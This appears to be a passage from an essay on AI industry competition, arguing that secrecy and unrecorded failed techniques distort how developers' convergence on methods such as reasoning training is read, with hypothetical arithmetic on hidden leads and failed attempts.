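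Yudkowsky also objects that the slightly worse version of a technique may not persuade a company's board to invest $100 million. This objection fits reasoning training particularly well. The research behind it developed gradually, but rivals made it a priority only after o1.

Secrecy can also weaken the effect of competition, because rivals can respond only to what they know about. OpenAI hid how it trained o1 but announced the results. If OpenAI had used the model only internally, other developers might have waited longer to invest.

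The public record can't reveal a lead that a developer keeps secret. It can also make steady progress look sudden. Suppose a developer is level with its rivals, improves steadily by 14 points a year and keeps each new model private for six months. When it releases one, the public sees a jump of 7 points. This makes it harder to use public scores to judge developers such as Anthropic, which tests some of its most capable models long before releasing them, if it releases them at all.

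### The techniques that failed

Techniques that worked get most of the attention, which can make competitors' decision to converge on them look wiser than it was. Dasgupta and Maskin note that historians of science seldom report failures, partly because the data are limited. For every recorded success, others presumably tried to solve the same problem and failed. Lists of multiple discoveries therefore understate how much effort people duplicated.

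Suppose ten techniques look promising, three developers try each one, and only two of the techniques work. Each failure attracted as many developers as each success, so convergence in this case doesn't indicate a good idea. Readers might conclude that it does if they see a history of only the two successes.

AI techniques could also disappear from the record this way. DeepSeek tried tree search and dropped it, which outsiders know only because the company chose to report its failures. If several other companies were trying tree search at the same time, they converged on it just as they did on reasoning training, but left little public record of it.

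Rivals' rush into a technique is weak evidence that it will work, especially if they are all reacting to the same announcement. To find out how well convergence predicts success, researchers would need to list the techniques that looked promising at a given date, before anyone knew the results, and count how many developers tried each one.
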